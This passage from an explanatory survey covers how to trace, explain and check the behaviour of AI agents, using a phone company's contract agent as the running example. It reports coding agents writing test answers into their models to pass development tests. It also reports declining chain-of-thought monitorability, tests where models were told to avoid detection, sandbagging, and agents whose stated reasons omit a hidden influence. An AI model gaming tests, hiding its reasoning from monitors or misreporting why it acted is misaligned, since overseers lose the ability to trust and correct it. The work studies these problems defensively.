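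Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on these statistics, is that every explanation should come in a packet with three parts: the explanation itself, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how far to trust it, such as the result of a rubric check or a rerun. The packet for the wrong contract change would include the lookup with its line number. A complaints handler who saw that number next to the mother's name could find the mistake in a minute.

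### Finding the step that went wrong

Other researchers do test methods against known locations. Their usual benchmark is Who&When, from 2025, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the definition in terms of what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ_i be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i. The decisive step is

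i* = min{ i : Z(τ_i) = 0 }

which is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. For the two-line customer, this is the lookup.

Choosing only the earliest step is a problem for the phone company. Suppose a second agent checked the change and approved it. Correcting the approval would also have prevented the harm, but the definition excludes it because it came later. That may not matter to a developer repairing the contract agent, but a company deciding whether the checking agent can replace the clerk needs to know about both errors.

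Methods for tracing failures in teams of agents are much better at identifying the responsible agent than the decisive step. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, identifies the right agent in 68.0% of failures and the exact step in 46.0% when an algorithm generated the team. When people designed the team, the figures are 73.0% and 29.1%. Without any special method, Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, found the exact step in 38.8% of failures for algorithm-generated teams and 18.9% for human-designed teams. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reported beating the previous best step accuracy by 4.40 points for algorithm-generated teams and 3.45 for human-designed ones. If they measured from scores like *FALAT*'s, the best method now finds the exact step about half the time for algorithm-generated teams and a third of the time for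 human-designed ones. Newer models might do better, although *FALAT* found that a larger model alone did not reliably help.

Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work. In *CoLFA* (2026), as in some other tests on Who&When, the model looking for the error also receives the correct answer to the task. The phone company has no such answer for its customers' requests. *BLADE* (2026) leaves the answer out, which is closer to real use. All of these tests also start from a run that somebody already knows has failed, whereas a wrong contract change can go unnoticed for weeks.

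The benchmarks differ in where their errors come from and how long the runs are, as a comparison in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) shows:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22.2 | Agents' own mistakes |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | Researchers inserted them |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | 156.3 | Agents' own mistakes |

Inserting errors into runs gives more trustworthy labels than using natural failures. With natural failures, somebody has to judge which step was decisive, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains only runs that succeeded originally but failed after one error was inserted, so the cause of each failure is known. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, and the runs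 in Who&When Pro are short.

Whether a step is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, yet many methods never make the correction and run the agent again. Liao and colleagues instead ask a language model whether a repair would have worked. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position, stated in its title, that the corrected run must actually be carried out. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, comes closer to that standard by replaying failed cases where possible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If this doesn't isolate the cause, it keeps the label "unknown", so that nobody retrains the model to work around a broken tool.

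A replay needs a copy of the billing system, since the company can't keep changing a real customer's contract. It also has to be repeated. Suppose the agent handles a certain request correctly in 60% of attempts. If an engineer corrects one step, reruns the rest and gets a good result, the correction may not be the reason, because the rerun would often have succeeded without it. The engineer has to rerun the case many times with the correction and many times without it, then compare the success rates.

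What anyone can find also depends on how much the company logs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, in which complete records, including the input each agent received, improved results by up to 76.5% over records of the agents' outputs alone. In the case of the two-line customer, the son's figure would first appear under the mother's request in the input to the plan search.

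### Turning a log into an explanation

Finding the decisive step doesn't show a customer or a complaints handler what the agent based its actions on. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for working this out from the log. The method splits the user's goal into separately checkable requirements, such as finding out how much data the customer uses and whether she travels. At each step, a language model assesses whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence for settling it, either in the agent's own notes and tool requests or in what a tool returned. Each assessment must cite a log entry, and fixed rules discard assessments whose citations are invalid.

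The rules then compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent picks a plan as though the customer never travels, and the log contains nothing about travel, the rules label the requirement "ungrounded". If a tool has already returned the customer's roaming record but the agent acts as though it were still missing, the label is "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model turns the labelled report into prose, using only what the report contains.

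Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 runs from question-answering tasks. For 32 of them, a human annotator built the report by hand from the log. The method's reports matched an average of 81.6% of the annotator's entries, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt. The single prompt was at a slight disadvantage, because the scoring is strict and the model had to handle a long log all at once. The variation between agents is more useful. Reports matched 90.4% and 84.2% of the annotator's entries for the two agents the researchers built themselves, but only 64.4% for an agent from an outside dataset, whose logs mostly contain its reasoning and no explicit tool calls. A company with incomplete logs would probably get a result closer to 64.4%.

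People also rated 97% of the explanations written from these reports as good overall, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly from the log. An AI judge was far more lenient, flagging only 11 of the 33 explanations that people had rated poor overall.

The method does not check whether the agent's final answer is correct. In the phone company's case, the method could rate the wrong lookup as well supported, since the log does contain a usage figure, unless the language model detected that the figure belonged to another line. Being true to the log is also a weaker property than faithfulness, because if the agent's written reasoning misstates why it acted, an accurate report will repeat the misstatement.

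### People reconstructing long runs

Some runs are too long for anyone to read in full. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 researchers who each gave an agent two research goals. The agent worked for an average of 84 minutes per run and produced about 170 items, including papers it had retrieved, hypotheses and experiments. Each participant then had 20 minutes to review each run, one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer and the other in Atlas, which draws the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out.

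Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window. All but one reported a lower workload with Atlas. Both interfaces gave access to the complete record, including the directions the agent had rejected, but participants using the chat window often failed to find those directions. So even if the phone company logged everything, its investigators might still be unable to find the decision that mattered.

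The study measured how well people felt they understood a run but did not test whether they were right. This gap matters because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found misplaced confidence among people using their improved interface. Encouragingly, one of the six participants in a week-long follow-up had gathered from a chat summary that an experiment had worked, then saw in the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

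Time also limits this kind of review. In earlier interviews, researchers often said they needed one to two hours to understand a single run. Runs that handle contract changes are much shorter, but the company could still review only those that led to complaints and a small sample of the rest.

### Explaining the system or the model

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for explaining whole systems. It points out that a mistake in reading the input at step t may affect the agent's reasoning at t+2 and its choice of tool at t+4, but cause a visible failure only at t+7. Separate explanations of each component don't explain how the mistake led to the failure, partly because they come in different forms, and nobody has a way to weigh a map of important pixels against a log of tool calls.

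They also argue that SHAP breaks down when it scores the components of an agent. SHAP gives each of n parts credit by considering all 2ⁿ combinations of them and measuring how much adding that part improves the result. Zhu and colleagues consider most of these combinations undefined or certain to fail, because an agent doesn't work without its planner or its tools. If an agent needs all three of its components, and every smaller combination counts as a failure and scores zero, SHAP gives each component a third of the credit. Every such agent would get the same scores, so the scores can't explain why a particular run failed.

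This objection applies to scoring components, but not in the same way to scoring the facts available to a model at one step, which is how the phone company uses attributions. Zhu and colleagues themselves call component-level interpretability "essential" for understanding individual modules, and Chaduvula and colleagues keep attributions as a complementary tool. The two sides disagree more about whether looking inside the model can ever explain a run than about whether to look.

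There is still a case for examining an agent's internal workings, because a log can omit the cause of a decision. Suppose the agent tends to put customers from certain postcodes on more expensive plans. Its notes might mention only data use, and every lookup and tool call might be correct, so an investigator with a perfect log would see only reasonable steps. To find the postcode's influence, someone would have to change the postcode and see whether the choice changes, or examine the model directly. Raza and colleagues make a related distinction between a developer fixing an agent, who needs access to its internal workings, and a customer, who needs a justification she can follow.

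A harder disagreement is about how to judge explanations of runs. Zhu and colleagues want to measure success by whether explanations help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent the model's internals. This standard would favor explanations that work in practice, but it would also accept useful explanations that are unfaithful, such as the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. Such explanations could stop being useful if the reader or task changed.

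In the phone company's case, an investigator would use both levels of explanation, first the log to find the step where the run went wrong, then an attribution to examine what drove the model's choice at that step. The company could use its existing attributions for this, but only if they are faithful.

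## Checking that the explanation is true of the agent

Faithfulness should be the easiest of the old results to keep, because its definition doesn't mention a reader. If the agent picked a cheaper plan because of low data use, that was the reason whether or not a clerk read the explanation. A company that had measured faithfulness properly might therefore expect the result to still hold after it removes the clerk.

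That is mostly right, but the company measured faithfulness on particular requests. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the model's reasoning is structured. The unattended agent may meet situations that the company's test never included, such as a complaint about a change the agent made itself.

What an agent is told about its readers can also affect what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes an evaluation in which telling the model that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately little reasoning. The phone company's agent may have had an instruction such as "a clerk will review this change", and deleting it could change the agent's explanations. So the company can keep its method for testing faithfulness, but it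 should repeat the test with the instructions and requests that the unattended agent receives.

### Stated reasoning, logs and measurements

An explanation of an agent can draw on the agent's stated reasoning, the log of what it did, or measurements of the model.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, or an option the agent considered and dropped, even if neither appears anywhere else. But the model produces it the same way it produces any other text, so it may leave out something that influenced the choice, or give good reasons for a choice the model would have made without them.

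A log shows what the agent did and in what order. If the surrounding software writes the log, the log doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. But it is much weaker evidence of the agent's motives. In OpenAI's example, a model that does badly on a task on purpose may act just like one that lacks the ability. But OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive behavior would often be clear enough from the actions alone.

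Measurements of the model include attributions, such as the phone company's list of facts, and methods that examine activity inside the network. These measurements could reveal an influence that appears in neither the reasoning nor the log. But someone still has to interpret what they show about the agent, and that interpretation can be wrong. A company that rents its model through a developer's interface usually can't look inside the network. But it can change the agent's inputs and record its outputs, which is enough for several useful tests.

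### Changing a supposed cause

The agent might be steering customers from certain postcodes towards more expensive plans. The explanations give low data use as the main reason for each choice and never mention location. The company wants to know whether the explanations are true. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An engineer takes 600 old requests from customers who use about a tenth of their data allowance and splits the requests at random into three groups. She runs the agent twice on each request in a copy of the billing system. Between runs, she changes nothing for the first group, raises the customer's data use to nine-tenths of the allowance for the second, and changes the customer's postcode for the third.

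| Change before the second attempt | Requests | Agent picked a different plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Higher data use | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Different postcode | 200 | 44 (22%) |

The row with no change shows how often the agent's choice varies by chance. Raising the data use changes the choice far more often than that, so the explanations are right that data use matters. But changing the postcode also has an effect, of 22 − 10 = 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

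√(0.22 × 0.78 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.036

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. The postcode seems to have altered the choice in about 24 of the 200 requests, beyond the 20 or so that would have changed anyway. If only two of the 44 explanations mention location, nearly all the explanations that should have mentioned it don't.

The explanations are unfaithful because of what they omit, although what they include is accurate. A clerk reading them one at a time could hardly have noticed the omissions. The test doesn't require a human judge, because a program can check whether two plans are the same.

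The test requires someone to suspect the postcode first. The altered record must also be realistic, since an agent that sees a London postcode next to a Glasgow address may react to the contradiction. A negative result wouldn't fully rule out that the agent used the customer's area, because it might infer the area from the shop where she bought her phone.

### Replaying, predicting and planting

A replay can locate the step where a run went wrong and test the agent's stated reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

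For the contract agent, an engineer could find the note "customer uses a tenth of her allowance", change it to "nine-tenths" and replay the run from there. If the agent still picks the small plan, it may have relied on the billing system's original figure rather than its own note. The original note would then be true but wouldn't have caused the choice. A capable model may also spot the false figure and correct it, which gives the same result as ignoring the note. So it helps to read a few of the replayed runs as well as count their outcomes.

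A faithful explanation should also help predict what the agent does next time. This is easy to test when the explanation is a rule, such as "customers who use less than a fifth of their allowance move down one plan". A program can apply the rule to the next thousand requests and count the matches. The company should compare that score with the score from guessing without the explanation. If always guessing "move down one plan" is right for 85% of these customers, an explanation that raises the figure to 86% adds almost nothing. Most explanations are too vague for a program to apply, so another model has to make the predictions, and the score then depends partly on that model.

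The remaining test is to plant a cause and see whether the explanation includes it. Murdoch and colleagues recommended doing this through a model's training data, but with a language model it is simpler to put the cause in the input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) first asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. It then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different answer, which the researchers have picked at random. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer and check whether the reasoning reflects the hint:

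mention rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

The phone company could do the same by adding a note to some test accounts saying that the sales team prefers a particular plan. It would also need test accounts without the note, because some switches would happen by chance.

Researchers disagree about what a low mention rate proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a mention doesn't prove the hint affected the reasoning, because a model may bring up the professor only when checking its final answer. The argument has some force, since any explanation leaves things out, and a hint that tips a close decision may leave every stated step correct. An engineer repairing the agent might accept that kind of explanation, but a customer who wants to challenge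 her new plan has more reason to object, because the omitted influence may have decided it.

### How often models state what influenced them

Early experiments of this kind were discouraging. *Lie to Me* describes one in which researchers added misleading patterns to the examples in a prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These patterns systematically affected the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

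A later test found that three models trained specifically to reason, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without that training. The test used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and one set of exam questions. All three models are also well behind those that companies now use for agents. The result is a reason to prefer a reasoning model for the contract agent, but not to assume that its stated reasoning is complete.

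An average mention rate also wouldn't be enough for the phone company, because a model might always mention a professor's opinion and never mention a postcode. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability for this reason. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out the important factor. The cited work found large differences between model families.

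### Whether written reasoning is still informative

Until recently, developers were fairly optimistic. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that watching a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In a separate study, also before Astra, OpenAI called models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, OpenAI gave Astra a task and asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers changed Astra's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the task had only a few valid solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken. In the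 rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a programming task. A grader supplied the correct answers.

OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which combines two rates. TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. By the usual definition, g-mean² is their product:

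g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything detects every real case but clears nobody, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that gets both rates to 80% scores 0.64. The results depended on what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
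| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

These tests did not push Astra to evade the monitor. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. When OpenAI compared passages of similar length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones. This helps explain the decline but offers users limited reassurance, because they get whatever length the model produces. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

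In a few tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one test of health questions, "Patient Opinion", the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did. What a model tells its user can therefore be more faithful in some respects than the reasoning behind it, so the phone company should test both.

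The scores also reflect mistakes by the monitor. When OpenAI's researchers read individual cases, they found that some of Astra's apparent advantages came from the monitor misjudging Sol. In one test, many of the misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example about which file operation needed the user's permission. Judging errors remain even without a human judge, so a company that runs such tests still needs someone to read a sample of the disagreements.

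The most worrying findings in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) come largely from separate tests in which the model was told to avoid detection. Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags can mean either less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to see, and the decline in monitorability makes it harder to tell which. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

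The trend may well continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and so can training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

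Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), this design change worried several outside safety experts, less because of Astra's own reasoning than because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which grew during reinforcement learning.

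OpenAI wrote in September that it would not accept a further decline in reasoning-based monitoring beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since reported even weaker monitoring in some tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Choosing a tariff is easy for a current model, which makes the phone company's agent harder to check. Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, so an agent built on such a model may not need its notes to reach a decision. The notes are then weaker evidence of how it decided. The company should repeat the test with planted causes whenever the developer updates the model, because a faithfulness result from last year's model is little evidence of how faithful this year's is. It should also record how often the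 reasoning is empty.

### Agreement with published explanations

A company could also check an explanation against one written by an expert. Researchers who study the insides of models often do this, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that it works less well than it seems to.

In one study, researchers built an AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, to explain circuits, which are groups of components in a network that together perform a task. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The agent examined each component separately, running experiments and revising its hypotheses. It made about 14 tool requests per component. Another model, GPT-5, then tried to match the agent's explanations to those that human researchers had published for six such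 tasks.

The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it had to explain a fixed set of experimental results in one go. Haklay and colleagues then examined how meaningful the agreement was.

Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Researchers had labelled one component of a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or part of a word just before the current one. In 150 new examples, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly questioned this label would lose marks.

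Claude also already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the sentence-completion circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the exact components and their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and its explanations didn't fully match the published ones, so nobody would have suspected memorisation from the results alone. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the same circuit. For another task, Claude could guess something close to the published explanation from the type of problem.

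To find out whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory can't explain all of its performance. At lower values of α, accuracy hardly fell, either because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

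The phone company could use this test. If a model writes explanations from the agent's logs, the company can shuffle the entries between customers before giving it the logs. If the model still produces the same sensible explanation, it is writing what such explanations usually contain. For the same reason, agreement with a tariff specialist is weak evidence of faithfulness. Low data use is the usual reason to recommend a cheaper plan, so the specialist and the model would both give that reason even if the agent had based its recommendation on the postcode.

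### A test of functional similarity

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. An explanation of a circuit usually claims that certain components do the same job. If they do, swapping one for another should hardly affect the model.

The test covers attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Each head has one part, KQ, that determines where it looks and another, OV, that determines what it passes on. The researchers swap the KQ parts of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions for the next word change, then do the same with the OV parts. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two effects:

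dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when a swap leaves the predictions unchanged and grows as the predictions before and after it differ more. Heads that do the same job should therefore be close together by this measure.

The silhouette score then measures how well the heads fall into the proposed groups. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The researchers averaged the scores for groups chosen at random, for the published groups and for the agent's groups:

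| Task and model | Random | Published | Agent (average) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Sentence completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

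The last column shows how consistently groupings with better scores were also closer to the published ones, measured by Kendall rank correlation (1 means the two rankings are identical). The published groups always scored better than random ones, which suggests that the test measures something real. The only task with almost no correlation is the one that includes the doubtful "previous-token head". The published groups for that model may be poor, or the test may work badly there, and we can't tell which from these results.

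The test has a larger gap, because it checks only which components belong together. An agent could correctly group the heads that copy names, then describe them as tracking verbs, and get the same score as an agent that described them accurately. The models are also tiny compared with those behind today's agents. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, which seems fair.

### What internal methods can establish

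Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, at first inspected individual neurons by hand. By mid-2024, they could apply sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many simpler features, to models with billions of parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and examines whether understanding models makes them safer. According to the survey, it is still unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

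How much an internal method can establish depends on the experiment. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's activity, might show that the contract agent's model represents the customer's postcode, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. To show that the postcode matters, someone has to alter the activity that represents it and see whether the choice of plan changes, as the engineer did with the customer's record. A positive result shows that this mechanism affects the choice in the cases tested. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms or show that the same one operates in other cases.

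Internal methods therefore cannot show by themselves that an agent is reliable. A faithful explanation can describe a bad decision, as it did when the customer's agent looked up her son's line. Even a correct account of the model leaves out the billing system, the tools and the order in which requests arrive, any of which can make a run fail. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on these methods.

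Internal methods can still be useful despite this objection, because tests of behaviour also have gaps. Barez and colleagues point out that standard safety training and testing may not deal with a model that behaves well only during training. An internal method might detect such a model before it does any harm. If the phone company finds a mechanism that steers certain postcodes to expensive plans, it has good reason not to let the agent run unattended. But it learns much less from finding no such mechanism, because the method may have missed it.

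## Testing an AI agent as the reader and judge of explanations

A faithful explanation still needs a reader who can use it. Without the clerk, the phone company might send each explanation to a second AI agent, which approves or rejects the contract change. A machine reader is an AI agent that receives an explanation and acts on it or judges it. A critic agent is a machine reader whose job is to find fault, and Sanchez and Yu would let one stand in for a human expert.

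The company needs to know whether its critic can work out from an explanation how the contract agent behaves, and whether the critic can tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds right. An agent could easily have one of these abilities without the other.

### Whether an AI reader can use an explanation

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a language model can use explanations of simple statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. Each statistical model prints a description of itself, such as an equation or a set of rules. The language model, GPT-4o, is given only this description and answers questions about what the statistical model would do. The share of questions it gets right is the "agent interpretability score", which measures simulatability with a machine as the reader.

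In one test, the researchers generate data from the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, and add a third variable, x₂, that has no effect. A linear model fitted to the data prints roughly this:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o then has to predict the output when x₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0. The correct answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. In other questions, it has to say which variable matters most, how much the output changes when one input rises, or which input would produce a given output. GPT-4o failed this last kind of question in the paper's illustration, although the equation contained everything it needed. This kind of question matters most to a customer who wants to challenge a decision, because she may want to know how much data she would have to use for the agent to leave her plan unchanged.

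Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests, randomly chose 43 for development, and held back the other 157. They then had coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent new kinds of statistical model. After each attempt, the agent saw how well its model predicted on 65 datasets and how many of the 43 development tests GPT-4o passed, and tried to improve both. Nine runs produced 467 models.

Among the earlier models, those that predicted best were the hardest for GPT-4o to follow. TabPFN, a large pretrained model, had an average prediction rank of 0.16, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, but GPT-4o passed only 17% of the held-out tests about it. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests about linear regression, which predicted much worse than TabPFN. HingeEBM, one of the new models, almost matched TabPFN with a rank of 0.19, and GPT-4o passed 71% of the tests about it.

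HingeEBM achieves this partly by leaving some of the model out of its description. It fits a set of bent lines to the data, then adds a more complicated model to correct the remaining errors, but it prints only a single straight-line equation without the corrections. Singh and colleagues show an example in which the output has a slope of 1.5 when x₂ is above zero and 0.3 when x₂ is below zero. The printed equation has a slope of 1.54 everywhere. When x₂ is −1 and the other variables are 0, the equation gives −1.54 − 0.12 = −1.66, while the true value is −0.3. The part of HingeEBM that it doesn't print captures the bend, so the full model's prediction should be much closer to −0.3. The description is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

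A machine reader could therefore follow the printed equation perfectly and still be wrong about the model. At least four of the ten models that Singh and colleagues selected for their final library make predictions with something more complicated than what they print. The paper openly describes this as a design pattern, and a simple approximation can be a good explanation if the reader knows it is an approximation. But a high simulatability score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

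### Whether the explanations help agents do real work

Singh and colleagues next gave the ten selected models to four data-analysis agents. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 research questions (unrelated to the failure-tracing method of the same name). Each question comes with a dataset and an analysis by experts. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and gave marks out of ten for correctness, completeness and clarity.

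| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot CLI (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The agents might have done better only because the prompt recommended a particular package. To check this, the researchers used the same wording to recommend two existing packages of interpretable models. The two Copilot agents' scores changed by −2.4% to +3.4%, so the recommendation alone can't explain their large gains. Codex gained almost 3% from either package, about a third of its gain from the new models.

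These results are good evidence that the new package helped, but weaker evidence about why. The new models also predict well, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their predictions from the effect of their readable descriptions. GPT-4o scored the analyses, and the coding agents had tuned the descriptions for GPT-4o to read, so its scores may favor analyses that quote short lists of coefficients. The gains were also smaller for better agents, which suggests that strong agents have less need for explanations designed for them. The paper reports that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but its detailed results show one small drop, from 7.9 to 7.7, for Copilot with Sonnet 4.5.

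### Explanations that contained the test answers

Some coding agents wrote test answers into their models despite instructions not to. Singh and colleagues noticed that certain models, especially from Codex at its highest effort setting, scored well on the 43 development tests but much worse on the 157 held-out ones. The models' descriptions often contained answers to the development questions, so GPT-4o could pass those tests without understanding anything about the model.

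After the researchers excluded models with suspicious gaps between their development and held-out scores, the correlation between the two scores was 0.65. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the same scores to decide which models to exclude. Without the held-out tests, however, they might have missed the cheating.

The wording of a question can also matter a lot. GPT-4o passed 87% of the time when a development test asked for the features with a negligible effect, but only 7% of the time when the held-out tests asked for the single feature with no effect. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A company that had asked only the development question would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's reliability as a reader.

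Results for one machine reader also may not apply to another. Singh and colleagues repeated the tests for 41 models with GPT-5.4 as the reader. The two readers mostly agreed about which descriptions were better (a correlation of 0.83), but GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. With GPT-5.4, HingeEBM's score fell to 50%. When the researchers reran the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the coding agent produced different kinds of model, and the best scored between 71% and 73%, only slightly above linear regression's 69%.

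No people took the tests, so the study doesn't show whether the new descriptions are any easier for a person to read, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A short equation may suit both kinds of reader, but a long table of thresholds that an AI can search in a second could be too hard for a complaints handler to use. If the phone company rewrites its explanations to suit the critic, it will need to test them again on the people who still read them, or keep a separate version for those people.

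### Whether an AI judge can resist a plausible explanation

A contract agent that makes a mistake will usually have an explanation for it. The explanation for the customer with two lines would cite low data use, and all of it would sound right.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how such explanations affect AI judges. In their benchmark, JUPE, a judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rates the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". One image, for example, is a chart of national incomes, and the question is which country ended the period second from the bottom. The answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, which had tried to answer 180 questions and got 96 of them wrong. It also wrote the explanations. Fourteen models judged each answer alone and then with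 different kinds of text attached:

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different image | 74.5% | 54.0% |

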